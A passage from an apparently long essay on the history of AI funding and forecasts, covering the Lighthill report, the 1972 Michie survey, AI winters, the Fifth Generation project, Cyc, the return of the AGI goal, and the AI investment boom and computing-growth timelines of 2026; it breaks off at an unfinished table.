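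| B: building robots, the "bridge" | To mimic human abilities such as hand–eye coordination or solving puzzles, without doing a useful job | Failing |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | To explain how brains and minds work | Respectable progress, mainly of benefit to psychology |

Lighthill argued that automation and brain science had clear but different aims. He thought automation had more in common with engineering, and brain science with biology, than they had with each other. AI was therefore a single field only if category B connected them by producing general methods that both could use.

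Lighthill concluded that it had not. In every area he examined, he found that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and that general-purpose programs had always disappointed. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had supplied their methods for judging a position.

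The strongest counterexample was a new program by Terry Winograd at MIT, which could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English and carry out instructions in it. Lighthill praised it highly, but pointed out that even a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about blocks. He expected automation and brain science to grow apart over the next 25 years, and category B to lose prestige and then money. He made no costed recommendations, but it was clear which work he thought the council should stop funding.

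### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical explanation for these disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among *b* actions at each step, the number of possible plans with *n* steps is

*b* × *b* × … × *b* = *b*^*n*

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at each step and its computer can check a million plans a second.

| Steps | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
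|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could check plans only three steps longer in the same time, so researchers could not simply wait for better machines.

Knowledge can solve the problem. If the robot has enough knowledge to rule out eight of the ten actions at each step, a 15-step plan leaves only 2^15, or 32,768, possibilities, which the same computer can check in a thirtieth of a second. Michie gives a real example in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One ether's chemical formula allows 11,428,365 molecular structures. A program called DENDRAL used knowledge of chemistry and data from a mass spectrometer to reduce them to 22,366, and one further measurement left a single candidate.

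Sometimes knowledge makes searching unnecessary. Suppose two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and a program has to cover the other 62 with 31 dominoes. It could try arrangements for a very long time. But none can work, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Michie admitted that nobody had written a program that could find such insights for itself.

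Lighthill saw the need for people to supply the knowledge as a serious setback for AI. His opponents thought representing knowledge in a machine was exactly the problem they should be studying.

### Michie, McCarthy and the other replies

Michie rejected the idea that category B was about building robots. He wrote that a robot was test equipment for theories of intelligence, as a wind tunnel is for theories of flight. Aerodynamics, he argued, is the link between aircraft and birds, not the wind tunnel. He acknowledged that the equivalent science of intelligence was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, although the United States was doing at least 20 times as much AI research as Britain.

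McCarthy made a similar argument in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that AI had its own goal, to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. Lighthill had pointed out that ordinary engineering had already produced automatic landing systems for aircraft. McCarthy replied that those systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

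However, McCarthy conceded that too many researchers got a computer to do something new without explaining how it worked. Some had also invented supposedly general methods and published forecasts based on them that turned out to be wrong. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would improve substantially by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best of them that year.

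The other respondents gave the council mixed advice. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said the B should stand for basic research, which the other two categories needed. But he thought much British work was about seven years behind that of the best American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum immediately. The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology but saw more scientific value in programs that modelled human thought.

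Events have supported both sides. Lighthill reported that most people who had studied general learning systems thought it unrealistic to expect them in the 20th century, and none arrived. He was careful not to speculate about anything after 2000. But he was wrong to conclude that progress would depend on splitting the field into specialities. Today's language models translate, write programs and prove theorems using one general learning method.

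### What 67 computer scientists expected

In 1972, while Lighthill was working on his review, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI answered a survey. One question asked how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at an adult human level. Michie published the results as a graph, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the numbers.

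| Answer | Implied date | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 25 | 40% |

Müller and Bostrom label the numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. The shares here treat them as counts. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, and nobody seems to have recorded how the organisers chose the participants.

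The median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was longer than the median in almost every later survey, which contradicts the common belief that early researchers always expected success within 20 years. But the choices were coarse, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Everyone who answered 50 years or less has turned out to be too optimistic.

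About half of the respondents saw a negligible risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Most of the others called the risk substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

By the time of the survey, machine translation had lost most of its American funding and the Mansfield Amendment was in force. Yet 44 of the 62 respondents put human-level AI after 2000, much as Lighthill did. He had quoted letters from respected scientists who thought machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000, but he also acknowledged that most researchers expected less than the boldest published claims. The argument in Britain was therefore more about whether such a distant goal deserved public money than about when AI would succeed.

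### How deep the winter was

An introduction to the republished report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. British AI lost money, but its two main groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, survived. Michie lost most of his influence at Edinburgh and accepted early retirement in 1982.

Lighthill claimed that year that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by ending its internal conflicts. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. By 1977 Edinburgh had a DEC-10, the computer Michie had wanted, and David Warren had written a fast version of the programming language Prolog for it. In 1982 two advisers, one of them Needham, recommended significantly increasing Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Britain's next large AI programme, part of a computing initiative called Alvey, grew out of a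 meeting that September.

It is doubtful that the United States had an AI winter in the 1970s. Haigh points out that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. In 1979 researchers founded the association now called AAAI, which published the 2025 survey on whether present methods can reach AGI.

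Membership figures measure interest rather than funding, and people at the few laboratories that had relied on ARPA may well have felt a loss. The term "AI winter" first appeared in 1984 as the topic of a public debate, and the encyclopedia article *AI winter* describes two of the speakers, Minsky and Roger Schank, as survivors of an earlier "winter" in the 1970s. But if an AI winter means a sharp fall in both funding and interest, Britain had a partial one and the United States had at most a mild one. Haigh places the real winter in the late 1980s in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

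### What the money could stop

Research on a subject could continue after the cuts ended a programme. When DARPA closed its speech programme, IBM and other companies carried on the work. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech recognition as students in that programme, moved to IBM and later founded Dragon Systems. DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984, after an interruption of about eight years, and in 1997 Dragon released a program that could take dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. It is hard to say how much sooner the product would have appeared without the interruption, since ordinary computers were too slow for it until the 1990s.

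A company could use a program that recognised speech or translated weather bulletins, but nobody could sell a partly built general problem-solver. Researchers who needed practical results therefore had a strong reason to choose narrower goals. Many turned to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a single subject, such as diagnosing blood infections.

Funding was only one reason for this change. Work on DENDRAL, which led to these systems, began in 1965, before any of the cuts, and its success had persuaded many researchers that specialised knowledge worked better than general methods. Most of the field's American founders kept their laboratories and continued to study intelligence in general. The researchers who moved to practical applications were mainly their students.

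## Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc and the return of the goal of AGI

Expert systems became a business in the 1980s, and their success revived much larger ambitions. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Two years later the American researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to give a machine common sense by writing down everyday knowledge by hand. Both projects outlasted the boom in expert systems, but the Japanese project closed after completing its plan, while Cyc attracted a series of new funders and was still running when Lenat died in 2023.

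### Computers built for logic

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the project through a new research centre, ICOT. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it employed around 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The early plans included machines that would hold conversations, translate between languages and interpret pictures.

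ICOT bet on logic programming. An ordinary program lists steps for the computer to carry out, whereas a logic program states facts and rules and leaves the computer to look for a proof. Suppose a programmer enters these three statements:

- Aiko is Ben's parent.
- Ben is Chie's parent.
- X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y, and Y is the parent of Z.

The computer can then work out that Aiko is Chie's grandparent without being given the steps. With thousands of rules, the search for a proof becomes very slow, so ICOT planned to use many processors at once, each following a different branch.

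Adding processors helps only if little of the work has to happen in sequence. If a share *s* of the work is sequential and *N* processors divide the rest perfectly,

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With 512 processors, a program that is 5% sequential runs only about 19 times faster than on one processor, and one that is 1% sequential runs about 84 times faster. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports speed-ups of several dozen to several hundred times, which was an achievement on such irregular problems. But even these speed-ups could not overcome the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described.

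The hardware arrived late but roughly as planned. A scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) pointed out that the Japanese had first promised 1,000 processors and now had 64. By 1992 ICOT had five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. It had about 1,000 processors in all, and had written an operating system for the machines and trial programs for legal reasoning and for analysing biological data.

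Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician who knew the researchers, reviewed the project favourably in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), praising it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. However, ICOT's own final account lists natural language among the future applications of its technology, although ten years earlier conversation had been one of the main reasons for building the machines.

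The project's machines also failed to find a market. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that specialised computers soon lost their advantage, and few programmers wanted to learn ICOT's language. The project succeeded as computer engineering, but it did little to show that fast logical inference leads to general intelligence.

### Replies that cost more than the project

Other governments feared that Japan would take over the computer industry, and the United States and Britain each started their own programme.

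| Programme | Country | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $417 million over 11 years |
| Strategic Computing | United States | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | Britain | £350 million over about five years, part of it from industry |

Alvey's budget was worth roughly $500 million at the time, so both replies cost more than the project that had provoked them. The real gap was probably wider, since Ishikawa's dollar figure implies an exchange rate of 130 yen to the dollar, but a dollar bought well over 200 yen in the early 1980s. The comparison is loose, though, because Strategic Computing and Alvey also funded work on chips and other technology that had little to do with AI.

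Through Strategic Computing, DARPA promised the armed forces a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The new money brought AI back into favour in both countries, about ten years after the Lighthill report. But the two governments provided it because they feared a competitor, and they had no reason to continue once that competitor stopped looking dangerous.

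### The crash of the late 1980s

For a few years the commercial case for expert systems looked strong. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that the parts in a customer's order would work together, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Many expert systems were written in Lisp, a language McCarthy had invented, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it.

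The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. By then, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well. The manufacturers' failure is weak evidence about whether AI worked, since customers could run the same software on other hardware.

Expert systems had a more serious weakness, which researchers called brittleness. Each program covered one subject and could not detect when a question fell outside it. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) recounts how a medical program diagnosed Lenat's Chevrolet with measles because the program had no way to distinguish a car from a patient. The systems were also expensive to maintain because specialists had to keep revising thousands of rules.

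By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired, according to the journalist Harvey Newquist's history of the industry. DARPA's computing office cut its spending on AI after a change of leadership in 1987 and shifted Strategic Computing towards faster computers.

Almost nobody in the field had planned for interest in AI to fall. In 1985 AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, invited cities to host its conferences of 1988, 1990 and 1991 and told them to expect 6,500 people. The notice appears on the last page of Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985), the article that set out the plan for Cyc. In the 1990s the conference drew only a fraction of that number. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica and knew Lenat for four decades, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*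 (2023) that by 1996 AI was "in the doldrums" and almost nobody seemed to take it seriously.

### Common sense, written by hand

Lenat had his own explanation for brittleness before the crash. His early programs searched for interesting ideas in mathematics and other subjects, and each made many discoveries quickly and then stopped. He concluded that they lacked the vast everyday knowledge that people use when their specialised knowledge fails. McCarthy agreed that common sense was important, and in 1983 he said that understanding it better was the key problem facing AI.

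Lenat thought a machine could not acquire this knowledge just by reading, because it needed common sense to understand what it read. He also thought that learners could learn only things close to what they already knew. He decided that people would have to write down enough knowledge to get the process started. He joined MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in Austin, Texas, in response to the Japanese project, and began Cyc there in 1984.

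Lenat and his colleagues started with encyclopedia articles but were mainly interested in what the articles left out. One of their examples has two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Anyone who reads them knows that Wellington outlived Napoleon, though neither sentence mentions it. Cyc would need rules such as these:

- People react to an event only if they are aware of it.
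- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear about it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.

Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death, so he must have known about it and been alive after it happened. If Cyc's knowledge base also includes the fact that he was in Europe, the program can infer that he didn't witness the death and that the news must have reached him. This is unsurprising under further rules, which state that news of famous people travels, especially to their enemies. Nobody would expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died on St Helena instead.

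Most such rules have exceptions. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The team first gave each rule a number for how certain it was, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat's progress report *CYC* (1995) explains that the system instead treated a rule as true by default within a stated context, then compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

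### The test that Cyc set itself

The plan of 1985 was unusually specific. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues expected one person to encode a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, that comes to

30,000 / 200 = 150 person-years

which a team of 15 could finish in a decade.

Lenat and colleagues also said how they would know whether the approach was working. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles, because the most general knowledge would already be in place. If the number did not fall, they wrote, they might have to find new ways of organising common sense to stop it from "continuing to explode in size".

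This was the right question to ask, because a team can finish writing down common sense only if it is a limited stock of knowledge, however large, and new subjects eventually stop requiring more. The team soon gave up encoding the encyclopedia and concentrated on the knowledge it left unstated, so nobody ran the test in its original form, but Lenat's later forecasts provide a substitute.

| Forecast made | What Lenat expected |
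|---|---|
| About 1990 | Cyc would know enough by 1995 to learn mainly by reading |
| 1995 | Very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years |
| Late 1990s | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025, according to press reports |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, about as much as a typical person knows |
| 2001 | Everything that humanity collectively knows by about 2011, followed by Cyc's own experiments |

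By 1995 the Cyc team had entered about a million rules and facts by hand, using some 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that year that this was the critical mass he had been aiming for, at which Cyc could start to collect knowledge for itself. Cyc did not go on to learn much on its own. In 2001 the number Lenat associated with a typical person was 100 million.

Cyc had about 30 million assertions by the early 2020s, having doubled roughly every five and a half years since 1995. At that rate it would reach 100 million in the early 2030s, about 25 years after Lenat's date. The amount of common-sense knowledge may still turn out to be limited, but Cyc's growth doesn't suggest that the team was getting close to encoding all of it.

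Lenat was less confident at the start than these forecasts suggest. In 1995 he recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun the work "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative. He may have misremembered, but his account suggests that people will spend decades on a goal they think they are unlikely to reach. Lenat became publicly optimistic only once he had a team and sponsors.

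### Who paid for nearly forty years

Cyc survived the crash because MCC's member companies had committed themselves to long-term research. In the mid-1990s, as that arrangement ended, Lenat founded a company, Cycorp, to continue the work. Before 2010, probably about half of Cycorp's money came from the American military and intelligence agencies. By 2016 it relied on commercial contracts.

Published figures for Cyc's total cost are hard to reconcile. Yuxi Liu, the historian of the project whom Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts it at $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or $100,000 per person-year. Cycorp has said the first decade alone cost $100 million. But Lenat put the effort up to 1995 at a "person-century", which at Liu's rate would have cost only about $10 million. Cycorp may have counted related research at MCC, or Lenat may have counted only some of the staff.

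At a meeting at Stanford in 1983, Lenat and other leading researchers estimated that Cyc's task would take between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years. If the figure of 2,000 person-years is about right, Cyc got roughly the labour its planners had asked for, though over four decades instead of one, and still did not become the machine they had hoped for. This makes its failure harder to blame on a lack of resources than that of fusion, whose supporters can point out that Congress never funded the plan that was supposed to produce a reactor.

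### What Cyc achieved

By the time of Lenat's death, Cyc was a large, working system. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that a logic that can express anything people can say in English normally makes inference far too slow. Cyc's engineers avoided this problem by using many specialised reasoning methods, so it could answer complicated questions in real time and list every step and source behind an answer.

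Some customers found uses for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider trading that Cyc helped to detect. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. This is a fair example of common sense, but a programmer could have added the same rule to an ordinary expert system in a few minutes. Most of Cyc's known commercial uses were similar to services that other software companies sold.

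Outsiders could seldom judge Cyc for themselves. Stephen Wolfram asked to try it several times over the years but never got access. Lenat eventually told him that he was worried Wolfram would think it was "bogus". When they talked, Lenat spoke less about common sense than about applications in defence and health care, where Wolfram's company often had better data. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base publicly in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may be one reason Cyc had little influence on AI research.

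Language models have since done much of what Lenat thought would need Cyc. In 1995 he gave the example of police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police in the first case and the demonstrators in the second, and Lenat argued that statistics about words could not determine what such pronouns refer to. Models trained to predict text now routinely identify the right group. Wolfram suspects that these models could also generate a great many of the statements that Cyc's staff typed in.

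In the last paper he published, Lenat argued that language models and Cyc needed each other. Models produced plausible text that was sometimes false, and Cyc could check it. As evidence, he and Marcus cited mistakes by the chatbots of 2023. One chatbot stated that Romeo kills himself, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Such errors have become much rarer, so they are weak evidence that today's models need Cyc. The more general idea, that a model should hand some of its reasoning to software that reliably follows rules, has held up better, though the software that models now use is not a library of common sense like Cyc.

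In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus expects Cyc to look more important in hindsight, because machines will still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it. In Dignity Memorial's obituary, *Douglas Lenat* (2023), Marcus says that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown part of the way. It is hard to see which part, because the approach that has worked best so far is the one Lenat rejected in 1984, in which a machine learns from text without being given the background knowledge first.

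### How the goal came back

During the 1990s most AI researchers worked on narrower problems, such as recognising speech, planning deliveries or filtering email. They chose these problems because they had clear tests and paying customers, and because researchers who promised human-level intelligence in a grant application after the crash were likely to embarrass themselves.

Some of the field's founders objected. Nils Nilsson, who had helped build the early mobile robot Shakey at Stanford Research Institute, complained in 1995 that the field was losing sight of its main goal. His 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, which is close to full automation of labor (FAOL). In articles from the same decade, McCarthy also urged researchers to aim for human-level AI, which he thought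 would need new ideas about common sense.

Both men were by then near the end of their careers, and neither changed the direction of the field. The people who did were mostly younger and had less to lose. They wanted a name that would distinguish their goal from the narrow work that was now called AI.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. In about 2002 the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays on machines that could think as broadly as people, and his former employee Shane Legg independently suggested the same phrase. The book came out in 2007. Goertzel and others held a workshop near Washington in 2006 and the first full AGI conference in Memphis in 2008. Many established researchers regarded these small meetings as eccentric.

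In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build general intelligence. Academic funders would probably not have supported this plan, but a few wealthy investors were willing to. Google, one of the world's richest companies, bought DeepMind in 2014, after neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images and speech. It then funded research whose stated aim had been almost disreputable ten years earlier.

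OpenAI followed in December 2015, partly because its founders were uneasy about Google's lead. Its backers pledged $1 billion but gave much less while it remained purely a charity. Its founding announcement used the term "human-level AI", and its 2018 charter used "AGI".

The founders of these companies inherited the goal from people like McCarthy and Minsky but adopted little of their methods. Both companies relied on neural networks, which Lenat and most of the field's early leaders had thought unpromising. Aiken had similarly taken up Babbage's ambition without studying his design.

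### Counting the groups

The goal of AGI had become unfashionable, but more than a few people were always working on it. Lenat's team continued throughout the 1990s, as did the researchers behind Soar, a program that Allen Newell and two younger colleagues had begun in the early 1980s as a general model of human thought.

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, made the first systematic attempt to count AGI projects and identified 45 in 30 countries. His list included Cyc and Soar as well as DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Some of that increase probably came from a more thorough search, so the actual number of projects may have risen by less than the 60% difference between the two totals.

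Both counts also depend on what qualifies as an AGI project. The lists included academic models of the mind and attempts to simulate the brain, and many of the groups were tiny. Most had no realistic chance of building AGI, but the counts still show that dozens of groups were pursuing the goal before ChatGPT made it famous.

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others have named AGI, or something beyond it, as their aim, and many smaller firms and university groups have joined them. The total is almost certainly higher than in 2020. But training a leading model now costs so much that only a few companies can afford it, and most of the smaller groups depend on those companies' models or on computing power that the same investment boom has financed. A count of projects therefore makes the effort look more secure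 than it is, because a fall in investment could affect nearly all of them at once.

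## The AI investment of 2026 and what a fall in funding would do to timelines

The large technology companies that supply most of the computing power for AGI research invested more in 2026 than their businesses brought in. In October and November, investors sold AI shares heavily. If spending slowed, forecasts of AGI for 2027 would hardly change, but forecasts for the 2030s could move several years later.

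### Who pays

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, mainly on data centres and chips. Much of the equipment will run ordinary cloud services, advertising and chatbots, so this isn't a budget for AGI. But AGI researchers need the same kinds of machines and often rent them from these companies.

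The companies used to pay for their AI investment with income from older businesses such as search advertising, online shopping and office software, but that income is no longer enough. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which found that they invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. This was the first time since 2011 that investment was larger. They cut share buybacks by 83% and, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), sold $218 billion of bonds.

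Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money to very different degrees. Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from its November IPO filing, described in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). OpenAI's come from documents for its investors, reported in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
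|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

The adjusted results leave out some costs. OpenAI's result excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two companies have also calculated revenue differently, but that cannot explain the gap between a small loss and one larger than the company's revenue.

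OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, so it needs investors to keep funding it. Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs, but it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $70 billion of those commitments falls due within 12 months, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, roughly what it owes in the first 12 months. The commitments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, so revenue has to grow by about 70% to cover them, before Anthropic pays its staff. That is plausible for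 a company that grew 47% in one quarter, but the commitments leave it badly exposed if growth stops. The filing also warns that Anthropic's partners may be unable to raise the money to buy the chips they have promised it.

Google is in a stronger position than either company because it could fund a large AGI laboratory from advertising revenue even if outside investors lost interest. A loss of investor confidence would therefore mainly make the attempt to build AGI smaller and slower.

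### The fall in share prices

Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, peaked on 6 October. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that they had fallen 47.5% by 20 November, while the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, had fallen 17.9%. Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, in the largest stock-market flotation ever. They fell 8.5% on their first full day of trading but stayed above their offer price.

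Investors had some reasons to sell that were specific to Nvidia, such as a scandal involving its chief executive and an investigation of its accounts. Across the industry, borrowing was also becoming harder, and many investors doubted that companies could keep spending so much. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to midterm votes for limits on data centres.

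Customers were still ordering when Nvidia's shares fell 14% in a day. The company had just reported very strong demand and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. In David Chalmers's terms, tighter credit is an unfavourable circumstance that may pass, while doubt that AI will ever repay the investment is a loss of motivation. Both were present in November, and it is impossible to tell from share prices alone which mattered more.

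### The argument over a bubble

In a bubble, people pay far more for something than its future income can justify. The gap between investment and cash flow is good evidence that AI spending could be a bubble. The credit-rating agency S&P has changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative and questioned Meta's ability to make money from AI, according to Expansión's *La IA no es un negocio rentable* (2026). 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports that S&P also expects the six biggest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

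The short life of chips makes this more worrying. AI chips may become uncompetitive within several years, so the revenue has to arrive quickly, whereas a railway can serve later owners for decades after its first investors lose their money. Some suppliers are also helping to finance their customers' purchases. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If Meta could not repay, these suppliers would lose money on the financing as well as future sales.

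The best counterargument is that the equipment is already earning money. Over the past year, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter. Microsoft invested less than planned, but only because other companies delivered computing capacity late. 王 also quotes an AI practitioner who argues that several quarters of negative cash flow may reflect the timing of investment, since a data centre costs a lot up front and earns the money back over years.

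In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found that valuations were inflated and that many companies applied the label "AI" to products that barely used it. It still distinguished AI from earlier technology bubbles because the leading systems had clear abilities and their developers had substantial revenue. Both reasons are stronger now, but there is also more evidence of strain, because the companies are spending several times as much.

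Signed contracts are weaker evidence than current profits. In July, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had almost $1.7 trillion in unfulfilled cloud orders, more than double the total a year earlier, according to 许's *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*. But Anthropic and OpenAI are among the customers. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $231 billion, or roughly 14% of that total, though the dates and definitions don't match exactly. If investors stopped funding AI developers, some of these orders would disappear because the developers couldn't pay for them.

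The evidence suggests that demand for AI is real but that spending has run ahead of it. Shareholders could lose a great deal of money even as the technology continues to improve.

### Cheaper shares, flat spending and an end to research

A fall in share prices, an end to growth in computing budgets and an end to AI research are different events, though people often talk about a crash as if it would end the research. Only an end to research would mean that people had given up on AGI.

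A fall in share prices leaves existing data centres intact but makes it harder for companies to raise money, because they have to sell a larger stake for each dollar and lenders become more cautious. Companies that lose money would be affected first. Staff paid partly in shares might also leave, though many would probably move to another AI company.

If funding falls far enough, companies may stop increasing their spending, but their computing power would still grow. Suppose a company tripled its computing power in the past year, from 33 units to 100. It now spends the same amount every year and keeps all its old chips, while each year's new chips give 30% more computing for the money.

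| | Computing power | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 200% |
| After one year | 187 | 87% |
| After two years | 299 | 60% |
| After three years | 446 | 49% |

Even if a crash held spending flat for three years, the company would end up with more than four times its present computing power. If its computing power had kept tripling every year, it would have 27 times as much. Flat spending would therefore seriously slow the growth in computing power, but would not come close to stopping it.

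Research would stop only if people also abandoned the machines they had already built. That is unlikely after a purely financial crash, since a bankrupt company's creditors would sell or rent out its chips, perhaps at prices universities could afford. Even the cuts that followed the Lighthill report left Britain's two main AI groups in place.

### Why the yearly chance of AGI could fall

Computing growth affects a forecast because many forecasters expect AI to need much more computing power before it reaches AGI. If computing power grows *g*-fold each year, a hundredfold increase takes

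years = log 100 / log *g*

| Growth each year | Time for a hundredfold increase | Date, starting at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3.3 years | Early 2030 |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | Early 2031 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | Spring 2038 |

Nobody knows whether AGI needs a hundredfold increase. For a forecaster who thinks it does, slower growth could matter more than any disagreement about algorithms. If growth stayed at fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and then dropped to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold increase would arrive in the middle of 2033.

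In 2025 Benjamin Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that a slowdown of this kind was likely between 2028 and 2032 even without a crash. AI has improved because companies have used much more computing power each year and hired many more researchers. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. Neither trend can last. The next large increases in computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and then trillions, and would require more chips and electricity than anyone could quickly supply. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so the research workforce has to keep growing just to maintain the pace.

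Todd concluded that if AGI has not arrived by the time growth slows, its chance of arriving in any given year will fall. Suppose a year of progress at today's pace gives a 10% chance of AGI if it has not already arrived, and the pace drops to a third of that at the start of 2030.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Present pace continues | Pace drops to a third in 2030 |
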